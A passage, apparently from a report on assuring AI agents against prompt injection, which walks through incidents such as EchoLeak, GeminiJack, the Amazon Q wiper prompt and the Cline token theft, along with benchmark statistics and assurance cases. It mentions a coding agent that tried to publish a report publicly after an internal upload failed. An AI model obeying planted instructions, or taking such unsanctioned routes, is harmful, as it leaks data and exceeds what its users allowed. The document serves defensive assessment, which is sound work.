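These are minimum sizes, and a good system can easily fail a test this small. For a limit of 5%, the exact minimum is 59 trials with no successful attacks, but a system with a true rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of passing. A test of 181 trials that allows up to four successful attacks supports the same limit, and the same system passes it about 96% of the time. The company must choose how many successful attacks to allow before it sees the results.

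The expected number of hostile attempts is often a guess, and it must include retries by the same attacker. Limiting retries, for instance by suspending an account after several blocked requests, reduces the risk and makes the guess less likely to be too low.

A limit on average yearly loss may also be wrong if one successful attack could ruin the company. The company could instead require no more than a 1% chance of any success in a year. With 100 independent attempts a year, that means a success rate of about 0.01% per attempt and 30,000 trials without a success, whatever each success would cost.

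For an adaptive test, each trial should be a new attempt to defeat the control on a separate case. He and colleagues used 40 cases. Even if every adaptive attack on them had failed, the upper bound on the attack success rate would have been about 7%, which is too high for every system in the table.

### When no feasible test is large enough

Few companies could pay for 30,000 adaptive attacks on a procurement agent. The spending caps reduce the requirement to 360, and a tester can verify the caps by attempting a few forbidden payments. The company gains more from limiting the loss than from trying to prove that a loss will almost never happen.

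Some failures are too rare for ordinary tests to detect. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that produces an unsafe answer once in a million tries. A tester who samples ten answers will almost certainly miss it. Kaur calculates that if a failure rate starts below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials can't meet a modest standard of evidence that it has halved. For harms this rare, Kaur argues, evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence.

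*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) proposes a way to measure rare failures with less testing. The method partly reverses a model's additional training to make a failure more common, measures the failure rate in the altered model, and uses the result to estimate the original rate. This may help suppliers, but most deployers can't alter a supplier's model this way. The estimated failure rate also doesn't predict what attacks people will invent.

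Better attackers can reduce the number of trials needed. In an example from Kaur, a red team breaks 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones. If three independent attempts by such a team all fail, the odds that the system is safe rise by a factor of 729. If the team broke 90% of both kinds, its failure would provide no evidence. These percentages are hard to know. A deployer can measure how often a team breaks systems with known weaknesses, but it has few systems known to be safe for comparison.

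When a jailbreak's harm comes from the answer itself, limiting that harm means restricting access to the capability, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, or withholding the capability.

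## Evidence from systems in use

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test but happen once a system has many users and real attackers. Records of systems in use can reveal such failures and show what attackers try. But these records contain only what somebody noticed, so they are better evidence that a control has failed than that it works.

### Leaks that researchers found first

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search its user's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal internal data by sending an employee a single email. The employee did not have to click on anything. If Copilot retrieved the email while answering a later question, a hidden instruction could make it leak confidential details through its answer. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe three controls that should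 have prevented this:

- A classifier looked for planted instructions in incoming content, but missed one that read like an ordinary request to a colleague.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but did not recognise every way of writing a link.
- A rule let the user's browser load images only from approved domains. One approved Microsoft service would fetch content from any address, so data could leave through it.

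The filter and the image rule were deterministic, and both ran as programmed. They failed because they did not cover every route out of the system.

The employee's access rights limited what Copilot could reach, but nothing in the product stopped the leak. Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public. Microsoft also began removing embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming content. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, and Reddy and Gujral report no victims. They call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it worked on a product in use.

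*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Both scores rate what an attacker could do, not how often anyone has done it, so they are not evidence of victims either.

Noma Labs, another group of security researchers, found a similar flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise and named it GeminiJack. According to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, an outsider could plant an instruction in an email, calendar invitation or shared document, and the assistant would follow it when an employee's ordinary search retrieved that text. The system did not reliably separate retrieved text from instructions, and data again leaked through an image address.

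Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Google changed how its products work with their retrieval and indexing systems, and separated the search tool involved from Gemini Enterprise. Noma claims that the fix addresses the underlying confusion between instructions and content. Google has not disclosed the technical details, so customers cannot check this. If David C is right about how models process text, changes to retrieval can reduce the confusion but probably cannot remove it.

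AI incident databases can fail to distinguish demonstrations from attacks. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) classes the flaw as a "hazard" because nobody had reported any harm. But the same database's explanation for another news story about GeminiJack describes direct harm from leaked data. Counting entries in such a database therefore requires checking whether each one describes an incident with a victim.

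### When attackers got through

In July 2025, an attacker planted an instruction in Amazon Q, a coding assistant that developers add to an editing program, telling it to delete files. The instruction was part of the product itself, so a filter on outside content would not have caught it. The limit on who could change the source code should have prevented the attack. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, found that an access token with overly broad permissions let the attacker add the code, which the next release then included automatically (*Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code*, 2025).

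AWS revoked the token, removed the code and issued a clean version. It says the malicious code reached customers but could not run because of a syntax error. No customer lost files, but this was because of the attacker's mistake, not AWS's controls. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 total installations of the extension, so a working version could have done a great deal of harm.

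An attack on Cline, another coding assistant, put unwanted software on users' machines in February 2026. Cline used an AI agent to sort the problem reports that anyone could file on its GitHub page, and let the agent run commands. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) explains that an instruction hidden in a report could take over the agent. The agent had few permissions of its own, but it shared temporary storage with the process that published new releases, so an attacker who controlled the agent could steal the publishing credentials.

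The researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January. Cline did nothing until he published the flaw on 9 February, then removed the agent within 30 minutes. It also tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong token. On 17 February, somebody used the token that still worked to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users had not asked for. Users downloaded this version about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to The Hacker News (2026).

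The damage was small because the attacker chose a harmless program. Rizwan describes how an attacker could have obtained the token but does not identify the text used to obtain it, so the role of prompt injection is a strong inference. Cline has since stopped using AI to sort reports and no longer keeps long-lived tokens for publishing.

Security companies reported more attacks in late 2026, though with little confirmed damage. Forever Security says it found a file of malicious instructions for coding agents on a customer's machine in time to prevent meaningful damage. It could not determine how the file got there, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. In October, Barracuda described phishing emails that contained a lure for the reader and hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers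 Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. The emails show that attackers are trying this method, but not that any assistant followed the hidden instructions.

In November, *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) described Haiou, a package for jailbreaking OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Haiou also changes the agent's trusted instructions so that the agent keeps advertising another company's service. Its victims therefore include users who set out to break OpenAI's rules.

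A far larger theft took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Dir.bg's *Фалшив AI инструмент помогнал за рекордната кражба от Binance* reports that in October the thieves used a hijacked computer to reach one of Binance's internal AI tools, which helped them take over a second developer's machine. They had first broken in with fake job interviews and tampered software. The account mentions no injected instruction, so this is not a confirmed case of prompt injection.

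### Counting attempts

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) provides the largest published count of attempts. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages, mostly static and in English. The archive leaves out most social media because it skips pages that require a login or forbid automated copying.

Google's researchers first searched for well-known phrases, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions. Most matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers then used Google's Gemini model to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it seemed out of place on the page. Finally, people checked the results.

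Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, such as one telling AI readers to change their tone. Others were meant to produce a fuller summary, promote a business over its competitors or keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and several were meant to delete files from the reader's machine. Google found 32% more malicious instructions in the February 2026 snapshot than in the November 2025 snapshot.

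Google counted attempts in the text of pages. It did not measure whether any agent read that text, obeyed it or had the access to carry it out. Google considered the file-deletion example it published unlikely to work. One instruction on a busy page could also reach more agents than a hundred on pages that nobody visits.

The 32% rise is hard to interpret because Google did not publish the number of pages behind it. An increase from 50 pages to 66 is 32%, as is an increase from 50,000 to 66,000. The search was also more likely to find crude attacks, since a skilled attacker can avoid the well-known phrases. Google's finding that most attempts were unsophisticated may partly reflect how it searched.

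Some later attempts had a clearer financial motive. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

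A company can use Google's trend to check whether its decisions would still be right if attacks increased. Suppose hostile emails to the assistant that cannot send emails also rose by 32%, from 24 to about 32 a year. The expected loss would rise from £2,400 to about £3,200. The filter considered earlier would still not be worth buying, because releasing the harmless emails it holds back costs £3,600.

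Surveys are weaker evidence than counts because people can only report attacks they noticed. Suppose attacks reach 600 of 1,000 companies and a third of those 600 notice. In a survey, 20% of the companies would report prompt injection. If better monitoring let two-thirds notice, the figure would double to 40% even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Some respondents would also count jailbreaks as prompt injection.

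Surveys are more reliable about what people have done themselves. A 2026 Menlo report on consumer AI found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Those figures give some indication of how much an attacker could reach, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed.

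### What a deployer's own records can prove

A log entry for a blocked action proves that a control stopped a particular request, but not that anyone attacked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that an automated check blocked while the company's staff were using Claude Code, its coding agent. In one, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public site. Anthropic does not attribute any of the three actions to an attacker.

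The number of blocked actions is also weak evidence of a control's accuracy. At one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure could be just as high if most of the blocks were mistakes. Someone has to read a sample of the blocked actions and decide which were harmful.

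An absence of alerts proves even less, because an attack may leave no trace where the deployer is looking. Researchers showed with ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's research agent, that a planted email could make the agent send data from the user's inbox to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the customer's own computers might have no record of the transfer, because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers. With EchoLeak, the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken image. In both cases, the supplier's logs are more useful than the customer's.

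The strength of a year without alerts as evidence depends on what share of attacks the monitoring would catch. If it catches 90%, the chance that two independent attacks both go undetected is only 1% (0.1²). If it catches 5%, there is a 29% chance that 24 independent attacks all go undetected (0.95²⁴).

A deployer can estimate that detection rate by planting harmless test items. For the email assistant, a test email could contain a hidden instruction to add a marked phrase to a draft. The staff who handle alerts should not know which emails are tests. If they catch 54 of 60, the measured detection rate is 90%, though the true rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. The result applies only to attacks like the planted ones, so the deployer should keep adding new kinds of test.

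Checking every item against an independent record provides better evidence than a lack of alerts. After the February attack, Cline downloaded every version it had published on the affected channel during the original exposure and compared the files with its source code. It found no other unauthorised versions. This check would have revealed a tampered version even without an alert. Cline had earlier relied on a management page that listed no active tokens while the exposed one still worked. It now tests whether a cancelled credential has stopped working.

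Records can also show how long a company took to respond. The dates for Amazon Q come from mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025).

| Case | First outside report | Fix | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | About four months |
| ShadowLeak | June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About two months |
| GeminiJack | June 2025 | By November 2025 | Up to five months |
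| Amazon Q | 23 July 2025, six days after release | 24 July 2025 | One day |
| Cline | 1 January 2026 | 17 February 2026, when it revoked the last exposed token | 47 days |

In all five cases, outsiders told the company about the problem. Companies seldom publish what they catch themselves, so internal monitoring may still work in other cases. But these five are a good reason to give researchers an address for reports and to make someone responsible for reading them. Cline could have removed its agent 39 days earlier if it had acted on the report when it arrived.

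The time to detect and contain an attack matters most when losses grow by the day, as they would with the procurement agent. When harm is immediate, a quick alert may not help. In a Salt Labs test of an agent called Manus, code from an email ran before Manus warned the owner, according to TechRadar.

### Do people notice harmful requests?

Many deployers treat human approval as their last line of defence. Claude Code originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic acknowledged in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop closely checking what they approve. Users approved 93% of requests according to an earlier Anthropic figure reported by Resilient Cyber, and 97% according to the August 2026 figures.

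A high approval rate does not prove that a reviewer is careless. If 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Testing whether a reviewer is paying attention requires a request they should refuse.

Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

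The automated check caught 800 commands that people approved. Using the check and human review together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the check alone.

Testers also refused dangerous commands less often as a session went on, from about 17% of them early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely explanation, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth request.

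The exact rates may not apply elsewhere. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The command was also plainly dangerous, whereas a real attacker would try to make the request look routine. Anthropic ran the study and published it to support making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable. But even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often as these testers did, they would still miss more than half.

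Anthropic's data on real use is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain some of the gap.

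Many users also avoid approval requests. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands. An administrator who confirmed only that the approval feature was installed would greatly overestimate how often people review commands.

### When approval counts as protection

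Human approval protects against an action only if the action cannot run without it. AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that two of its coding tools could run certain commands without human confirmation, and that invisible characters could sometimes disguise those commands. Ordinary software should therefore enforce the approval step, as the payment system does for the procurement agent, and users should not be able to turn it off for high-impact actions.

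The approver also needs information that the attacker cannot alter. Barracuda describes an invoice email with hidden text that instructs the assistant to list a change of payment details as a priority. A clerk who reads only the assistant's summary may approve the change. The payment system should show the clerk the old and new account numbers, and the clerk should confirm the change with the supplier by phone, using a number already on file.

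Approval requests should be rare enough for people to think about each one. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This suggests that people pay more attention to one substantial decision than to dozens of small ones, which is another reason to save approval for actions that could do serious harm or cannot be undone. The difference does not prove that they would spot an attack, since they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

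Even a careless approval satisfies the Australian rule, so the deployer should measure how often approvers refuse planted harmful requests and use that rate to estimate losses. The earlier estimate of the email assistant's expected loss, £2,400 a year, assumed that having staff send its drafts would cut the cost of a successful attack from £50,000 to £2,000. If every successful attack instead produced a draft that leaked data, and staff stopped only 13.6% of those drafts, the expected loss would be about £52,000 a year. If staff stopped 90%, it would be about £8,200.

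Staff may well read a letter to a customer more carefully than a programmer reads a routine command, but the company should test this before relying on it. Until then, it should estimate its losses assuming that staff will send every draft.

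## Supplier reports, audits and assurance cases

A company can plant harmful drafts to see whether its staff stop them, but it can't test everything its email assistant depends on. For the rest, it needs evidence from others, mainly suppliers' test reports, auditors' findings and certificates. Most of this evidence concerns a system that differs in some way from the one the company will run.

### What a system card reports

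AI laboratories usually publish a system card when they release a model, describing its abilities and the safety tests it went through. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks and prompt injection separately, and readers need to interpret the two sets of results differently.

OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect it in use. One test used a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cyberattacks. In another, the attackers read the model's answers and adjusted their approach over several turns. OpenAI reports the results of the second test by the number of attempts an attacker is allowed. With ten attempts, the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. This is more useful to a deployer whose users can keep trying than an average per attempt. But because the safeguards were off,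 the results probably understate how hard the finished product is to jailbreak.

The fixed test favours the new model, Astra. OpenAI's attacker models wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly, as OpenAI acknowledges. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data. This helps to show that Astra learned to resist more than the attacks it was trained on, but it doesn't make the comparison with older models fair.

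OpenAI reports two results for indirect prompt injection. On its own test, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell by a factor of 18. The other test used 1,810 attacks from competitions run by Gray Swan. Within 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time with safeguards on, about a third of the 27.0% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

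Some of the gap arises because the first test counts single queries, while the second counts scenarios in which at least one of 15 attempts worked. The attacker may also matter, because in its own test OpenAI uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker it also uses to train its models.

OpenAI has also retired two of its older injection tests because recent models score close to the maximum on them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports the same problem with commonly used robustness tests. Replacing such tests is sensible, but it means a deployer often can't track one measure from one card to the next.

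### One model, many figures

Anthropic also uses Gray Swan's benchmark. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 gives an attack success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Both companies also tested GPT-5.6 Sol with 15 attempts, but Anthropic reported 20.0% and OpenAI reported 27.0%. The attacks, the settings or the version of Sol may have differed, since OpenAI warns that its comparison figures can come from later versions of older models. Without knowing the cause, a deployer shouldn't combine the two cards to rank models, for example by concluding that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra.

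Results for a single model can vary far more. VentureBeat compared figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports results by product, number of attempts and safeguards. The table shows these figures alongside the later results.

| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 writing code, safeguards off | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, safeguards off | 1 | 17.8% |
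| Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, safeguards off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Gray Swan's benchmark, safeguards on | 15 | 8.5% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise Opus 4.6 with the first row, and a rival could just as truthfully quote the third.

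A reported attack success rate of zero needs to be interpreted as carefully as any other figure. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, this result would rule out only attack success rates above about 2.3%.

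The company with the email assistant could easily misuse these figures by letting the assistant send email again because Opus 5's attack success rate for one attempt is 0.2%. The company removed the ability to send because a filter would have needed to hold the rate at 0.2% to reduce the expected loss as much. But if the 24 hostile emails a year came from 24 attackers who would each try 15 times, the relevant rate would be 2.0%, and the expected loss would be £24,000 a year instead of £2,400. The benchmark also replays attacks collected earlier, so it resembles a fixed test more than an attacker who studies this particular assistant. An average over many kinds of task may also hide a weakness in email.

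The instructions given to a model can matter as much as the choice of model. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases without a policy on when to ask the user for approval, and in 7.4% with one. For Astra, the policy lowered the rate from 6.8% to 4.3%. OpenAI lists the policy as the default for users, but a company that writes its own agent has to check whether the agent has an equivalent.

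The security company NeuralTrust notes that, in Anthropic's results, Opus 5 scored consistently better on safety with the system prompt from Anthropic's chat product than through the API without that prompt. Anthropic recommends that developers who use the API add comparable safeguards.

System cards are still useful for choosing a model, particularly when one tester has compared many models in the same way. Gray Swan began publishing such comparisons in late 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, on Gray Swan's tracker, injections succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. No plausible difference in settings would close that gap, so a deployer could reject the second model for an agent that reads outside email. Gray Swan says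 it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia, one of the companies it ranks.

The number of attacks a supplier has tried is much less informative. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model on attacks found by one of two automated tools. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The model trained on the larger collection did worse against new attacks, which hijacked 19 of 40 tasks in its worst result, compared with 11 of 40 for the other model.

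The test was small, but the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the other three setups. The researchers think this happens because an automated tool tends to reuse a trick that works, so thousands of successes may be rewordings of a few attacks. A supplier that advertises its attack count should therefore also say how many different techniques the attacks used.

### Relying on the vendor's summary

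Some large firms do not even read the system card. In late 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, examined how a group of them used AI. In its letter to the industry, APRA (2026) criticised boards for "an overreliance on vendor presentations and summaries" without sufficiently examining risks such as unpredictable model behaviour.

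The firms would often have struggled to find out more. APRA found little evidence of contract terms on audit rights, model updates or notice of incidents. AI also comes built into other software, so a firm may not know which model it is using or who supplies it. *APRA's AI letter* (2026), a commentary by the law firm MinterEllison, recommends contracts that give the customer inspection rights and notice of model updates and changes to data handling. It adds that customers have to enforce these terms.

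A bank may be able to negotiate such a contract, but a museum probably can't. The museum can still ask the supplier in writing which model version it will get and which of the safeguards in the system card come with the service it is buying. If the supplier won't answer, the museum should assume it will get none of those safeguards. It can accept that risk because its bot has no tools and no private data.

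### Examine, interview, test

An audit can cover what a system card leaves out, including the deployer's own software and staff. NIST's guide to assessing security controls, SP 800-53A, gives assessors three methods. They can examine a control by inspecting documents, settings or records, or by watching people at work. They can interview the people who run or use the control. They can also test it by operating it under set conditions and comparing the results with what should happen.

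An assessor of the procurement agent could examine the list of the agent's credentials and the payment system's caps. They could ask a finance clerk what she does when a supplier's bank details change. They could then submit a payment of £501 with the agent's credentials and see whether the payment system refuses it.

SP 800-53A uses the same three conditions for effectiveness as NIST's *Risk Management Framework*: a control must be implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. Examination can do much to establish correct implementation. An interview may reveal that a control does not operate as intended because staff don't follow the written procedure, though people tend to describe what they should do. A test is usually needed to determine whether the control produces the desired outcome.

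Assessors record each finding as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". They can't apply either label to a filter that misses 4% of attacks without knowing what miss rate is acceptable, so the deployer has to set that threshold before the assessment.

SP 800-53A also lets organisations choose assessment methods and how thoroughly to apply them, according to the assurance they need. This is reasonable, since the museum's bot doesn't warrant a penetration test. But a supplier can say it assessed a control under SP 800-53A when its assessor only read the policy and spoke to the manager, so a buyer should ask which methods the assessor used for each control that matters.

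### What a certificate requires

Certificates offer to save the buyer this work. How much they save depends on whether anyone had to attack the system to award them.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for managing AI, requires an organisation to assess risks and impacts, assign responsibilities, audit itself and define how it will verify and validate its systems. The standard does not mention prompt injection or set a pass mark for tests. An auditor checks whether the organisation has a suitable process and follows it, so an organisation can be certified on the records of weak tests if those are the tests its process requires.

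The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, which assigns duties to each company in the supply chain. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) recommends that companies building AI applications have independent assessments at least once a year and after significant changes. The assessors' methods should include adversarial testing only "where applicable", so an assessor who decided that it did not apply could complete this part of the matrix without attempting any attacks. The guidance on repairs is firmer. After fixing a fault, the provider should check that the fix works, and for AI systems the check may include red teaming.

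The matrix requires less of customers. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tells them to obtain the provider's audit report or certification, look for gaps that affect their own use and raise any concerns. They should also track whether the provider fixes critical findings and whether those fixes address the risks in their own setup. This is good advice, but a customer that follows it may still rely on a report whose author never tested for prompt injection.

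AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, comes closest to requiring proof. As first published in 2025, it calls for outside testers to attack the agent every three months, and covers both prompt injection and jailbreaks. The company also insures AI agents, so it has a reason to care whether controls work, but it also has a commercial interest in selling certification.

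| Scheme | Proof that bears on these attacks | How often | Can a firm pass without anyone attacking its system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Records that the firm follows its own process for testing and managing risk | Certificates normally last three years, with yearly surveillance audits | Yes, if its process does not call for attacks |
| AI Controls Matrix, audit section | An independent assessment, with adversarial testing where applicable | Yearly, and after significant changes | Yes, if the assessor decides that such testing does not apply |
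| AIUC-1 | Attacks by outside testers | Every three months | No |

A yearly interval is long for this technology. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by the end of the year Gray Swan's tracker listed GPT-6.2 Astra. A certificate from the previous spring would have described an agent whose underlying model had since changed. APRA found the same problem inside firms, which relied on checks at a single point in time even though models can change or degrade afterwards. Few validated their systems continuously.

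Certificates require so little partly because testers lack agreed methods. The Frontier Model Forum says many security problems with agents still have no standard benchmark or adversarial test. NIST's August 2026 draft on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, instead describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The system then goes through a series of "events" and "tools" that produce data on whatever the organisation wants to measure.

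NIST's new AI evaluation framework combines several kinds of test, so a company could include a fixed set of attacks, a red-team exercise and a trial with its own staff in one assessment. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, stresses that the framework is designed for flexibility. It therefore can't serve as a certificate, because two companies could both follow it and test entirely different things. A buyer would need to read the assessment itself.

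### Claim, argument, evidence and doubt

An assurance case is a written explanation of why the evidence shows that a system is safe enough to run. Suppose the company with the procurement agent has a system card, an auditor's report on the payment system and a red team's results. Someone still has to explain why these justify running the agent. Engineers have long used assurance cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft.

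An assurance case starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. An argument breaks the claim into smaller ones, each supported by evidence. A good case also records how the claim could still be wrong.

UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes how a hypothetical developer could show that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse of an AI assistant low. The developer first has a red team try to get harmful help from the assistant and measures how much effort this takes. It then uses the result to model how many would-be criminals that much effort would deter and how much harm the rest could do. If the estimated harm is below its limit, the developer releases the assistant. It repeats the estimate during deployment so that it can respond if new jailbreaks raise the risk.

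The strength of this example is that every number has a use in the argument. "Seven hours to jailbreak" means little alone, but here it helps estimate how many people are likely to succeed. The weakest step is predicting how people will behave from the effort required, because nobody has good data on how soon a would-be poisoner gives up. The red team's skill and the chance that someone publishes a jailbreak are also uncertain. A reader who rejects one of these assumptions can change it and see whether the conclusion still holds.

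A deployer's assurance case can be shorter. For the procurement agent, the main claim might be that a hijacked agent can't cost the company more than £6,000 before someone notices. This claim needs three smaller claims to support it.

1. Every payment the agent makes goes through the payment system. The evidence is an inspection of the agent's credentials.
2. The payment system refuses anything above £2,000 a day. The evidence is a set of refusal tests.
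3. Staff would notice wrong payments when they check each working morning. The evidence is a trial with planted payments.

This argument is based on the assumption that the attacker already controls the model, so it does not use the system card. The card is relevant to a separate claim about how often a hijacking is likely to happen.

### The case against the case

The usual objection to assurance cases is that they encourage one-sided argument. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and most of them also want the project to go ahead. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this objection in 2011 and argued that analysts should try to show that the system is unsafe.

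The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had flown for about 30 years, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. A deployer makes the same mistake if it treats a year without alerts as proof that its controls work.

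The remedy is to have someone else try to defeat the assurance case. The OCC lists independent challenge among the sources of assurance for banks. The challenger must not depend on the project's success, and needs the authority to reject the case and the skills to assess it. APRA found that many internal audit and risk teams lacked the expertise or tools to assess AI, particularly agents.

The challenger should write down what they tried and what they found, so that the person who accepts the risk can see whether the challenge was serious. Appointing a challenger isn't enough. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser who, according to Haddon-Cave, failed to check the work properly.

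Someone challenging the £6,000 limit claimed for the procurement agent might check it against a calendar. The limit assumes that staff check payments on Monday morning after an attack on Friday. At Easter, British offices usually close from Friday to Monday, so an attacker who took over after Thursday's check would have five days at £2,000 each. The possible loss would be £10,000, which makes the claim false. Testing the model with injection attempts would not have uncovered this problem. The company can correct it by having the payment system also stop the agent once it has spent £6,000 since the last staff check.

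### Three evidence files

The table illustrates what the deployers of the three systems from earlier sections might keep on file, assuming each deployer approves its system on 1 January 2027. No regulator or standard prescribes these contents.

| | Museum bot | Email assistant that cannot send | Procurement agent with spending caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The bot has no private data to leak and can take no action | Nothing leaves unless staff send it, and they stop at least 80% of harmful drafts | A hijacked agent can cost at most £6,000 between staff checks |
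| Evidence about the design | A copy of the settings | Inspection of credentials, refusal tests for sending, remote images and links | Inspection of every route to the company's money, refusal tests for every cap |
| Evidence from suppliers | The system card for the version in use | The card, and written answers on which safeguards apply | The card, written answers and a contract that requires notice of model changes |
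| Attacks on the system | An afternoon of attempts by staff | A search for other ways out by two specialists, and 60 adaptive trials without a success | 360 adaptive trials by an outside team without a success |
| Test of the people involved | None | Staff stop at least 54 of 60 planted drafts | Finance staff face planted false invoices and changes of bank details |
| Independent challenge | None | A security specialist from another department | An outside reviewer who reports to the finance director |
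| Expires | 31 December 2027 | 30 June 2027 | 31 March 2027 |

The museum's file could fit on a page. Its claim doesn't cover offensive or false answers because the museum has decided to accept those, and the head of visitor services should record that decision in the file.

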